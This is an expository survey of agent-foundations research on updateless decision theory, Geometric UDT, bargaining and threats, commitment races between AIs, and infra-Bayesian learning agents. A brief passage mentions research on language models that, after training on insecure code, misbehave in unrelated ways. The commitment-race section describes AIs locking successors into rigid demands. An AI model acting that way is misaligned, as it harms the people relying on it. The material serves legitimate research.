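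The project update attributes most of Demski's hopes for 2026 to condensation, Eisenstat's new theory of concepts. Demski hoped it would help define ideas such as agency and alignment for agents whose basic concepts change as they learn. The tiling theorems assume a fixed list of observations and actions, so they can't yet describe trust between a person and an AI that understand the world in different terms.

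### An argument for people who doubt UDT

While planning the next theorem, Demski kept thinking of friends who were not convinced by UDT at all, and in February 2026 wrote an essay for them. In it, Demski argues against the view that the rival theories do not conflict because UDT is about which policy is best, and CDT and EDT are about which act is best. Demski attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, and it resembles MacAskill's.

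Demski thinks this reconciliation is too easy because it treats a decision problem as only a set of beliefs and a list of options. That is enough for giving advice, but someone designing an agent also needs to know how an agent could come to be in the situation. Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a process that can run with any decision procedure plugged in. The process may call the procedure several times, including on situations that never arise, but cannot read the procedure's code. It returns a world and a payoff.

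This definition makes it possible to check whether the beliefs in a story are accurate for the agent who holds them, a property Demski calls calibration. The smoking lesion fails this check for CDT. Suppose everyone in the population follows CDT and knows it. They all smoke, so smoking can't be evidence of having the lesion, and the statistics in the story are false. If only this agent follows CDT, the statistics may be true of other people but don't apply to the agent. Demski thinks it is unfair to blame a decision theory for results that come from false information.

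Demski counts Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes as sound, although it seems to have a similar defect. Suppose that Omega fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one behind on finding the large one empty. An agent that would do so never finds the large box empty, so the story as told cannot happen to that agent. But Omega can still check what any decision procedure would do on seeing an empty box, and then fill the box or not. An agent that would leave the small box gets the large prize. Judged by average results, UDT wins here and in counterfactual mugging.

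One commenter had the opposite intuition. They found the smoking lesion fairly well defined, since an imperfect correlation leaves room for someone with the urge to smoke to resist it, but thought that taking both boxes shouldn't count as an available action when the predictor is perfect. Demski's essay answers the second point with a fallible Omega, which could fill the large box with a probability equal to its belief that the agent will leave the small one. Every combination of box and choice can then occur, and the argument for leaving the small box still holds if Omega is accurate enough.

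Another commenter objected that if Omega considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, an agent that sees an empty one should obviously take whatever is there. This is correct, and UDT gives the same answer, because Omega's decision doesn't depend on what the agent does with an empty box. Demski's argument works only in the version where Omega considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. A footnote to the essay says that the differences between versions do not matter much on most theories, but in this example they change what UDT recommends.

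The result also depends on which beliefs have to be accurate. Demski's preferred standard lets Omega ask what the agent would do after an observation that may never really occur. A stricter standard requires the agent to have accurate beliefs every time anyone consults it, even inside a prediction. The agent could then be sure only that it *seems* to see a full box, and would have to give the right probability to existing only in Omega's reasoning. An agent that updates can do well under this stricter standard. dxu made much the same argument in defence of FDT when he suggested that a blackmail victim might be hypothetical. Demski favours the looser standard because it appears to cover more problems, but could imagine being persuaded that the two are equivalent.

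David Lewis, who defended CDT, would have rejected both standards. He wanted a theory that could advise slightly irrational people, including those who do not know themselves well. Demski replies that a designer does not build in flaws on purpose. His definitions clarify the disagreement, but someone who agrees with MacAskill could accept all of them and still deny that an agent should judge its act by how well its decision procedure does on average.

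Demski also concedes that UDT has a drawback that CDT and EDT avoid. For each decision problem, some version of UDT does best, but no single version does best in all of them, because the agent has to supply its own prior. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, plus some causal information in the case of CDT. One remedy Demski suggests is to let the agent's state include both its current beliefs and a prior that can change, which leads back to open-minded updatelessness.

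The essay's last argument draws on agents in nature. A heart pumps blood, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and the parts of an animal mostly serve a shared purpose. Demski thinks an agent's decisions should fit together in the same way, and they don't if its earlier self would pay to constrain its later self. But the shared purpose need not be to do well on average across all the worlds in the prior. An agent might care only about the world that turns out to be real, so that how Omega's coin landed is part of what it cares about. Demski allows such an agent to refuse to pay. The idea is not fully worked out, but it grants doubters much of what they wanted, because refusing Omega would then reflect the agent's values and need not be a mistake.

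## Bargaining research after the closure

In the version of UDT that Demski sketched in 2024, an agent chooses its policy through bargaining among the possible worlds in its prior. But the sketch gave no reason for a world to join a deal it could only lose from. In November 2025 Demski made the idea concrete in *Geometric UDT*, which applies the Nash bargaining solution inside a single agent, with the agent's rival hypotheses as the parties. Work on bargaining between separate agents also continued after 2024, mostly outside MIRI's old team.

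### Learning what people value without updating

Someone might believe both that a superintelligent AI should use UDT and that it will have to learn human values from evidence, because people cannot write them down. These beliefs seem to conflict, since a UDT agent never updates. Demski tests this apparent conflict with an example that grew out of a discussion with the LessWrong user cousin_it.

Suppose people have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, and give them even odds. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and one full of rainbows is worth nothing. Within three seconds of being switched on, the AI will have seen enough of humanity to know which they value.

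Always making puppies has an expected value of 45, and always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. Learning which one people value and then making it has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. UDT therefore chooses to look at the evidence and act on it, so there is no conflict.

The answer changes if people's values also cover worlds other than their own. Appel had noticed this problem and used the term "nosy neighbors" for hypotheses under which a policy's value depends partly on what the AI would do in worlds where the hypothesis is false. If people value puppies in this way, they want the AI to make puppies even in the world where people value rainbows.

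Suppose that both hypotheses are nosy, and that goods in the other world count exactly as much as goods in one's own:

| Policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

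UDT now always makes rainbows, even after seeing conclusive evidence that people value puppies. In that case, its policy is worth nothing to them.

Demski argues that values can depend on a world that does not exist, because one world can contain facts about another. For example, someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. Even without a simulation, if mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics contains a good enough description of both worlds. Someone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical rule that generates moving shapes on a grid, already has values of this kind if they care about the patterns in the abstract as well as on a screen.

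Beliefs, like values, can give someone a reason to care about the AI's policy in the rainbow world. If Omega simulates that world and creates or destroys real puppies depending on what it finds, even someone who cares only about real puppies has to care about the AI's policy there. Lizard World, from Demski's 2024 essay, caused a problem in the same way.

One response is to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. Demski rejected this because human values may be nosy. In the essay, Demski suggested calling the other hypotheses "nice neighbors", but a reader objected that such neighbors wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured.

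### The proposal

Geometric UDT starts with a prior that someone has already divided into hypotheses. The disagreement point is the policy that an updating agent would follow, such as one using EDT after taking in the evidence. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that point:

argmax_π Π_i [E(U | H_i, π) − E(U | H_i, π_b)]

Here H_i is one of the hypotheses, π is a policy, π_b is the updating policy, and E(U | H_i, π) is the expected utility of π if H_i is true. The symbol Π_i means the product over all the hypotheses.

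The updating policy gives each hypothesis more influence as the evidence for it grows. The outcome under each hypothesis should be at least as good as with that policy, which ordinary UDT does not guarantee. So if people do value puppies, they get at least as much as an ordinary updating AI would have given them.

In the nosy version of the example, the updating policy is worth 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Always making rainbows would gain 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and lose 90 under the puppy hypothesis, so the product is −9,000. Splitting the worlds between the two goods does not help, because only the total amount of each good matters under these values, and any extra puppies come at the expense of rainbows. There are no gains from trade, so the agent keeps the updating policy. Making the good that people don't value would give both hypotheses the same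 values as the updating policy, so the agent also needs a rule that breaks ties in favor of the disagreement point.

### An invented case with something to trade

A different, invented case shows what a bargain would look like. Suppose each world is poorly suited to making the good that its people value. The AI can make 40 units of puppies or 100 of rainbows in the puppy world, and 40 of rainbows or 100 of puppies in the rainbow world. Both hypotheses are nosy, as before:

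| Policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (the updating policy) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Make the other good | 100 | 100 | 3,600 |
| Always make puppies | 140 | 0 | −4,000 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 140 | −4,000 |

Geometric UDT swaps the goods, which raises the value from 40 to 100 under both hypotheses. If people value puppies, the AI fills their actual universe with rainbows, and the puppies they get in exchange exist only in a world that is not real. That is a good deal only if people care about those puppies as much as real ones. If the AI has wrongly concluded that they do, the swap is worth nothing to them, whereas the updating policy would have been worth 40. Geometric UDT therefore protects only the hypotheses in the prior.

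With even odds, ordinary UDT would also swap, since the swap has an expected value of 100 and always making the same good is worth only 70. The two theories differ when the prior is lopsided. If the AI starts out 80% sure that people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 0.8 × 140 = 112, so UDT makes only rainbows and leaves nothing for people who value puppies, while geometric UDT still swaps.

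Demski also gives a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, which gives more likely hypotheses more weight. In the 80% case, the AI would then devote 18% of the rainbow world to rainbows instead of puppies. The policy would be worth about 107 if people value rainbows and 82 if they value puppies. The second figure is still more than twice the value of the updating policy under the puppy hypothesis.

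The chosen policy is Pareto optimal, so by the complete class theorems it maximises expected utility under some prior. In the invented example, swapping is the best policy under any prior that gives rainbows a probability between 2/7 and 5/7. An agent using Geometric UDT therefore behaves like an ordinary UDT agent with what Demski calls a "fair prior", which may differ from the "honest prior" that describes its actual beliefs. Geometric UDT differs in this respect from Garrabrant's geometric rationality, which violates one of the standard axioms of expected utility.

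### How to divide the prior

The proposal gives little guidance on how to divide a prior into hypotheses, although the division can change the agent's decision. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the updating policy is to refuse to pay Omega. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the coin toss, paying has a higher expected value than refusing, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the tails hypothesis $100 worse off, so the agent refuses.

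Demski suggests that weighting the gains by probability makes the result depend less on the division. Weighting does not help here, because the tails hypothesis still loses whatever its weight. Whoever divides the prior is in effect deciding which facts the agent should update on, a question Demski's 2024 essay had left open. Geometric UDT gives a formula for open-minded updatelessness, but someone still has to make that decision.

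### Objections to Geometric UDT

Demski raised one of the most serious problems in the essay itself. Suppose the prior in the invented case also includes two opposite hypotheses, that people want as many bridges as possible and that they want as few as possible. Swapping puppies and rainbows doesn't change the number of bridges, so both hypotheses gain zero. The product is then 60 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the updating policy, and the agent has no reason to make the swap. Building more bridges would not help, because one hypothesis would gain and the other would lose. A reader asked whether a single conflicting pair could have this effect, and Demski confirmed that it could.

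If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the updating policy for all of them. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning methods. The essay suggests requiring gains only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the true human values, but it does not explain how to choose the coalition.

Another reader pointed out that the product of two losses is positive. In Demski's nosy example, an AI that made nothing would lose 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. The product is 9,000, so the formula as written would rank an empty universe above the updating policy. The reader acknowledged that this is easy to fix by considering only policies that produce no loss under any hypothesis.

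The same reader worried that the weighted version would favour unlikely hypotheses whenever the gains were smaller than 1. It would not, because changing the units of a hypothesis's utility multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The deepest disagreement was over whether UDT's answer needed correcting at all. One reader argued that if which world is real makes no difference under either hypothesis, there is no point in finding out, and the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe what people want, as when someone cares equally about two things. But if the odds describe people's uncertainty about their own true values, Demski thought the AI should serve those values, whichever they are, because always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if people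 turned out to love puppies.

The reader replied that this distinction disappears if values are assumed to be nosy. People who are unsure of their values, but who would want whatever they value imposed on every world, still expect more from rainbows. Demski answered that Geometric UDT is known to be better by people's true values, whatever they are. That claim is too strong, because if people really do value rainbows everywhere, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them and Geometric UDT only 100. Geometric UDT is, however, never worse than the updating policy for any hypothesis in the prior. Demski seemed to recognize the strength of the objection in an earlier draft posted with the reply, which said that the argument for tying an AI's values to people's relies on those values not being nosy.

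In this example, Geometric UDT works like insurance. It lowers expected value from 100 to 95 to make sure that people who value puppies get something. An agent that trusts its probabilities and utilities has no reason to accept this loss, because its utilities already reflect how bad the worst outcome would be. Demski suggested that the case for Geometric UDT might be stronger if people cannot put probabilities on their possible values, but did not develop that argument.

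A third reader proposed a simpler fix, giving the AI a local goal from the start so that it would serve the values it finds in the world it is in and ignore all others. This would restore learning, but the AI could not fully serve people whose values really are nosy.

### The ROSE value since 2022

Appel's ROSE value of 2022 was the best-developed attempt at a split between separate agents that does not reward threats. It has had no published successor. Its main weakness is that threats to punish particular responses can still benefit the agent who makes them. In a comment under the original post, Appel, writing as Diffractor, announced a replacement that would avoid this problem, found that it didn't, and then reported a different one that provably did but still needed a lot of work. Appel's later posts were about infrafunctions, which are a tool for robust optimisation, and about making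 UDT computable, in the unfinished UDT1.01 series.

Appel suggested a way to deal with games that have several ROSE solutions. Each of these solutions is better for both parties than tossing a coin to decide who dictates the outcome. The parties can therefore treat the choice among the solutions as a new bargaining problem, with its own ROSE solutions, and repeat the process. Each round should guarantee both parties more than the last, leaving little to argue about if they stopped after ten rounds. Appel had not proved that this works, and noted that Harsanyi had proposed a second round of bargaining for a similar problem.

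Other questions from the 2022 post are still open. Appel had no proof that the ROSE value is unique in games where both players have real choices. Appel also did not know how to handle private information, or whether anything like the ROSE value would follow from more basic assumptions about how agents decide.

### Giving in to threats some of the time

Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers received more follow-up work. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) extends it to all kinds of threats and commitments. The agent works out what the other side would have received from a fair outcome, then gives in just often enough that the other side can expect slightly less than that from making the threat. If the agent knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, it does not give in.

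In Samin's higher-stakes version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, they get nothing. Samin treats tossing a coin to decide who swerves as the fair outcome, worth an average of 2 to each driver. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, the agent should swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given. The agent expects to lose about 4, compared with 1 if it always swerved and 100 if it never did.

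A reader had thought of a simpler rule for dividing $10: accept any offer with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but it loses more money to rejected offers. An offer of $4 succeeds 40% of the time, compared with about 83% under Yudkowsky's rule.

Both rules assume a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a proposer demands $9, gets it about half the time, and otherwise offers an even split, which the agent accepts. The proposer then expects about $7. The agent can prevent this by refusing all later offers, but it would also lose honest deals, such as when the other side learns something new and offers a better price. Samin suggested turning down every opening offer, explaining the rule, and applying it only to the other side's final offer. The reader who had raised the problem still saw no way to stay open to honest second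 offers without being exploitable, because it can be hard to tell whether a second offer reflects new information or is a tactic.

Another reader asked what the agent should do about a boulder rolling towards its car. It should swerve, but that gives its opponents a reason to make themselves resemble boulders. Samin replied that an agent should swerve for natural boulders and stand firm against any that someone created to influence it. To follow this advice, the agent has to know why its opponent won't yield. One commenter compared such opponents to customer service staff whose job is to send people away with nothing and who have no authority to negotiate.

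Samin thought the rule made it intuitive that smart agents would not threaten each other or enter commitment races. A commenter who recommended the Center on Long-Term Risk's research was not convinced. Much like Soto, the commenter objected that a threatener has as much reason as its target to adopt a fixed policy, and Samin's extension does not answer this objection. Targets might have an advantage because they can cooperate with each other, but other asymmetries may favour threateners.

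A reader also asked whether anyone could derive these outcomes mathematically from a decision theory. Someone else recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

### A new model of commitment races

Most of the new work on commitment races comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the demands are incompatible. Each could instead commit to 60% only if the other has not made a conflicting commitment. But an opponent who knew this would make a high demand and wait for the AI to back down, so each AI may decide that the unconditional commitment is safer.

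In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), two agents, Alice and Bob, each eventually commit to a program that will bargain for them. Once each agent knows the other's program, the programs output their demands and what they will do if talks fail. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

The race happens before that point. Each agent can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. So the agents have options between committing in ignorance and waiting. For example, Alice might hand her remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory and will choose the program once it knows more.

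Alice may also want to close her channel. While she is still working on a sophisticated program, Bob might consider locking in a high demand. He would do so only if he expected it to influence her, so she can discourage him by showing that she will not find out. This is the blindfolded driver's strategy from the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, and it has the same risk, because Bob might close his channel for the same reason.

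DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the other, and allows both to be wrong about each other. For example, two drivers who each keep going because they expect the other to swerve are not in equilibrium, and they crash. Another of the organisation's 2026 posts, summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview*, argues that the equilibrium assumption is confused, and that researchers should work out which beliefs agents could reasonably hold and what would follow.

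The model leaves out reputation, private information, commitments that are not fully credible and the choices of the AIs' developers. It is descriptive and has no theorems, and DiGiovanni left its main implications for later posts. It does not yet show how likely commitment races are, or whether capable agents would avoid them. Soto, who argued in 2024 that updatelessness would not prevent commitment races, has co-written papers on how training a language model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.

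Research on safe Pareto improvements tries to reduce the harm from a failed race. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, however they would have bargained without it. For example, two AIs could keep the demands they would have made anyway, but agree that if those demands clash, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They do not have to agree on what is fair, which is where Kokotajlo's two AIs failed. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied agents that bargain through programs able to respond to each other. Under certain conditions, each agent has its own reason to adopt a change that leaves it no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the usual game of Chicken, two drivers who would have crashed and lost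 10 each would then lose at most 1 each. One condition is that agents can verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances, and DiGiovanni is not sure that all the conditions will hold. Agents might also demand more once a clash harms them less. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found that such improvements are available in many more randomly generated games if the players can also pay each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that a shortage of researchers is holding back its work on the subject.

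## Other research programmes on the same problems

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme also studies agents that others can predict or copy. So does research that grew out of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and a team at Google has recently taken up this work. Problems like counterfactual mugging usually assume that the agent already knows how the predictor, Omega, behaves, but in both of these programmes the agent has to learn this.

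Bayesian learning is hard to apply when the world contains other agents like the learner. A Bayesian agent spreads its probability over a list of hypotheses and shifts it towards those that predict well. The standard guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose that Alice and Bob play a game many times, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. Alice's best strategy, given her uncertainty about Bob, may be outside the class that Bob is considering. If Bob adds it, his best strategy changes, and the new one may be outside the class that Alice is considering. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies of players who reason about that class. Ehud Kalai, who also helped devise the CoCo value, posed the problem with Ehud Lehrer in 1993. Demski and Garrabrant discussed it in their survey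 of embedded agency.

### Sets of probabilities instead of one

Kosoy and Appel introduced their approach, infra-Bayesianism, on LessWrong in August 2020. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some things open. For example, a hypothesis about traffic might describe a car's mechanics exactly but only set limits on how other drivers behave. Mathematically, it is a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set, and the agent does not assign probabilities to the members of the set. It judges each act by its worst expected value over the set, and chooses the act for which this is highest:

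max over a of [min over μ in K of E_μ(U | a)]

Here a is an act, K is the credal set, μ is a distribution in K, and E_μ(U | a) is the act's expected utility if μ is correct.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the rule with bets on balls drawn from an urn. The agent knows only that between 30% and 70% of the balls are red. It values a ticket that pays $100 if the next ball is red at $30, and it puts the same value on a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is not red. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either result would value each at $50.

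This caution can protect the agent from someone who knows more than it does. If a Bayesian agent can choose either side of a bet, it always takes one, because at least one side has an expected value of zero or more. Kosoy imagines Omega, who can predict the agent, offering only bets on which the agent will pick the losing side. The agent keeps losing, and even if it suspects that Omega is cheating, it has no Bayesian reason to refuse. With the urn above, an infra-Bayesian agent would turn down a $1 bet at even odds on either result, because each bet's worst-case expected value is 0.3 × $1 − 0.7 × $1 = −$0.40.

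An agent that chooses by the worst case can end up abandoning its plan when new evidence arrives. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If someone draws a yellow ball, the agent wins $90. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and bets on red or black, again for $90. Before the draw, the better plan is to bet on black. Black and yellow together make up 60 of the 90 balls, so this plan is worth $60 whatever the proportions, while betting on red might be worth only $30. But if the agent just rules out yellow when it learns the ball isn't yellow, it would switch to red, because there may be no black balls, while a bet on red is still worth at least $30.

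The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this by keeping track of what the agent would have won in the cases it has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), where λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount of value. After the agent observes an event L, the pair becomes, before a final rescaling,

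(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

where μL is the part of μ in which L happens and g is the payoff. The added term is the expected payoff from the cases in which L does not happen. If the urn contains y yellow balls, this is y dollars. Betting on black is then worth (60 − y) + y = $60, and betting on red is worth 30 + y, which could be as low as $30. The agent sticks to black, much as a UDT agent sticks to the policy that looked best from its prior. If the set has only one member, the rule gives the same results as ordinary updating.

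### Newcomb's problem and its variants

Kosoy and Appel originally modelled Newcomb's problem by letting an adversary decide whether the opaque box is full. To represent an accurate predictor, they gave infinite reward to any outcome that contradicts the prediction. The adversary wants the agent to do badly, so it never picks such an outcome:

| | Box is full | Box is empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
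| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent therefore takes one box. A critic on LessWrong objected that the infinite reward was an artificial way to rule out unwanted cases, and that the theory only produced the results its designers had built into it. Kosoy replied that a newer version assigns those cases zero probability instead, and that the more important question is what an agent can learn.

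A similar objection applies to the implementation by Aryal and colleagues, although it does not use infinite rewards. In their version, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The predictor can read the agent's policy, including any randomisation, and is right with probability α. Taking one box has an expected value of $10α, and taking both has an expected value of $(10(1 − α) + 1), so one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent chose correctly at every accuracy they tried. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty that called for worst-case reasoning. It chose by comparing whole policies, as UDT does.

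Decision problems are a better test when they are repeated. According to Kosoy, almost any reasonable learning algorithm that faces Newcomb's problem every day learns to take one box, because it finds the box full on the days it does. Ordinary learning fails in repeated counterfactual mugging, where paying Omega costs $100 each time the coin lands tails and brings no visible benefit, but an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to pay. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Kosoy said that the theory solves basically all the paradoxes MIRI had written about.

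This holds only for problems that meet a condition Kosoy calls pseudocausality. Two versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes show what the condition excludes. In one, from Demski's February 2026 essay, the predictor decides whether to fill the large box based on what the agent would do if it found that box empty. An agent that follows the UDT policy of leaving the small box would visibly contradict the prediction if the large box were empty, so it gets the million even in the worst case.

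In the other version, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box on finding the large one full. If the agent has this policy but the adversary leaves the large box empty, the prediction is wrong, but the agent can't show this because it never faces a full box. The worst case is therefore an empty box, and the policy guarantees no more than taking both boxes would, so an infra-Bayesian agent may not get the million that a UDT agent gets.

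Kosoy doubts that any learning agent should be expected to succeed in this case. To learn, an agent has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, but to get the million, it would have to keep acting on that hypothesis. The critic expected more from learning agents, and Kosoy replied that there was probably a theorem showing that this is impossible. The difficulty disappears if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where she is wrong 1% of the time.

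An agent using Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, a 2021 extension for agents that are part of the physical world, takes one box even in the excluded version if the problem is repeated. But it differs from a UDT agent in other problems. Suppose an agent presses button A or B before playing Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. A UDT agent takes one box, but a physicalist agent might take both because it does not count a version of itself that pressed the other button as itself.

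### Results since 2024

Most of the recent theorems concern bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In Kosoy's version, the agent has a class of hypotheses, one of which is true. In each round, an adversary picks the outcome probabilities from the set that the true hypothesis allows. The agent's regret over T rounds is T × V* minus its expected total reward, where V* is the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee per round. In 2024 Kosoy showed that, for a large class of problems, the agent can limit its regret to a constant multiple of √T, so its average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

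Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended this to a much wider range of problems, including ones where each round is a long sequence of actions. They also showed that the agent need not do badly when nobody is working against it. If several hypotheses are true of the world, its average reward nearly matches or exceeds the best guarantee any of them offers. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

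Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the hypotheses are linear constraints and the options and outcomes each form a ball. The algorithm keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible, and plays the option with the highest guaranteed payoff over that region. If the average outcome falls too far outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region and chooses again, which happens only about log T times in T rounds. Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. If the outcomes form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best option.

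Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the hardness results themselves, along with a weaker regret bound of T^(2/3). They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T, lowering it from about 10,000 to 1,000 over a million rounds. Other agent foundations researchers had reported worse results from AI assistance earlier in the year, though in this case the model was improving an existing answer to a question Kosoy and Pathak had already stated precisely.

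Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Paul Rapoport, who had written *Understanding Trust* with Demski and Hsia, supervised the project, and the training programme SPAR and its parent organisation Kairos supported it. In one test, the agent chooses between two options that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a safe world, nothing else can happen. In a risky world, the better option sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky:

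| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with an accurate prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who thinks 1% are risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with an accurate prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Choosing for the worst case protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but when most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of a well-informed Bayesian agent. The agent handles only small problems with a few possible outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended it to decisions with several steps.

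MIRI has paid for part of Kosoy's work. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in a year at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which then consisted of Kosoy and Appel. Besides MIRI, the funders were the British government's research agency ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. The appeal raised nothing, but Pathak was working at CORAL by October 2026. His paper with Kosoy acknowledges support from ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

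### Cooperation between infra-Bayesian agents

In a repeated game, an infra-Bayesian agent can secure its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma from Yudkowsky's 2013 post, this is 2 per round, the payoff from mutual defection, while mutual cooperation yields 3. By the folk theorem, almost any pair of payoffs above these minimums can be an equilibrium. Kosoy found the maximin guarantee disappointing because an agent can achieve it by learning the rules without learning anything about the other player.

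Kosoy later announced a stronger result, with the working name "infra-Bayesian haggling", in which the agents converge to Pareto optimal outcomes. This would rule out constant mutual defection. The result depends on assumptions about the agents' priors and learning algorithms, and Kosoy had not written out a full proof when announcing it. The agents also seem to proceed by trial and error rather than by coming to understand each other.

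Even a complete proof would leave the bargaining problem open. In Yudkowsky's four-round example, the lopsided deal of (14, 9) and the fair outcome of (12, 12) are both Pareto optimal. Yudkowsky's rule and Appel's ROSE value were attempts to choose between such outcomes.

Kosoy hopes to extend the approach to games played only once, using Demski's idea that all games are repeated in logical time. Computing power spent on thought experiments would take the place of time. In the hardest case, agents meet once and read each other's source code, but must first learn from many earlier meetings how source code relates to behaviour. Kosoy had only vague ideas for solving this case.

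### Reflective oracles

Kosoy drops the requirement that one hypothesis describe the world completely. Researchers on AIXI keep this requirement and look for a class of hypotheses large enough to include the agent itself. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans accordingly. But no computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains another AIXI.

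In 2015 Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this called a reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that a program can ask whether another program, even one that uses the same device, will output 1 with a probability above some number. The oracle answers correctly unless the true probability equals that number, in which case it can answer at random.

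This freedom to randomise avoids paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong. The same thing happens in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players consult the oracle, the only consistent prediction is that each shows heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

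*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents of equal power, each reasoning about the same class. Its proof covered games whose rules the players do not know, but did not fully settle Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor, completed the argument. Wyeth is at the University of Waterloo, Hutter is at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, Leike is now at Anthropic, and Taylor has left MIRI and is at the Median Group.

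Their class of strategies includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian players who reason about the class. Such players learn to predict each other and converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they know the rules of a repeated game. Players who don't know the rules can still converge by using Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act for a while as if it were true.

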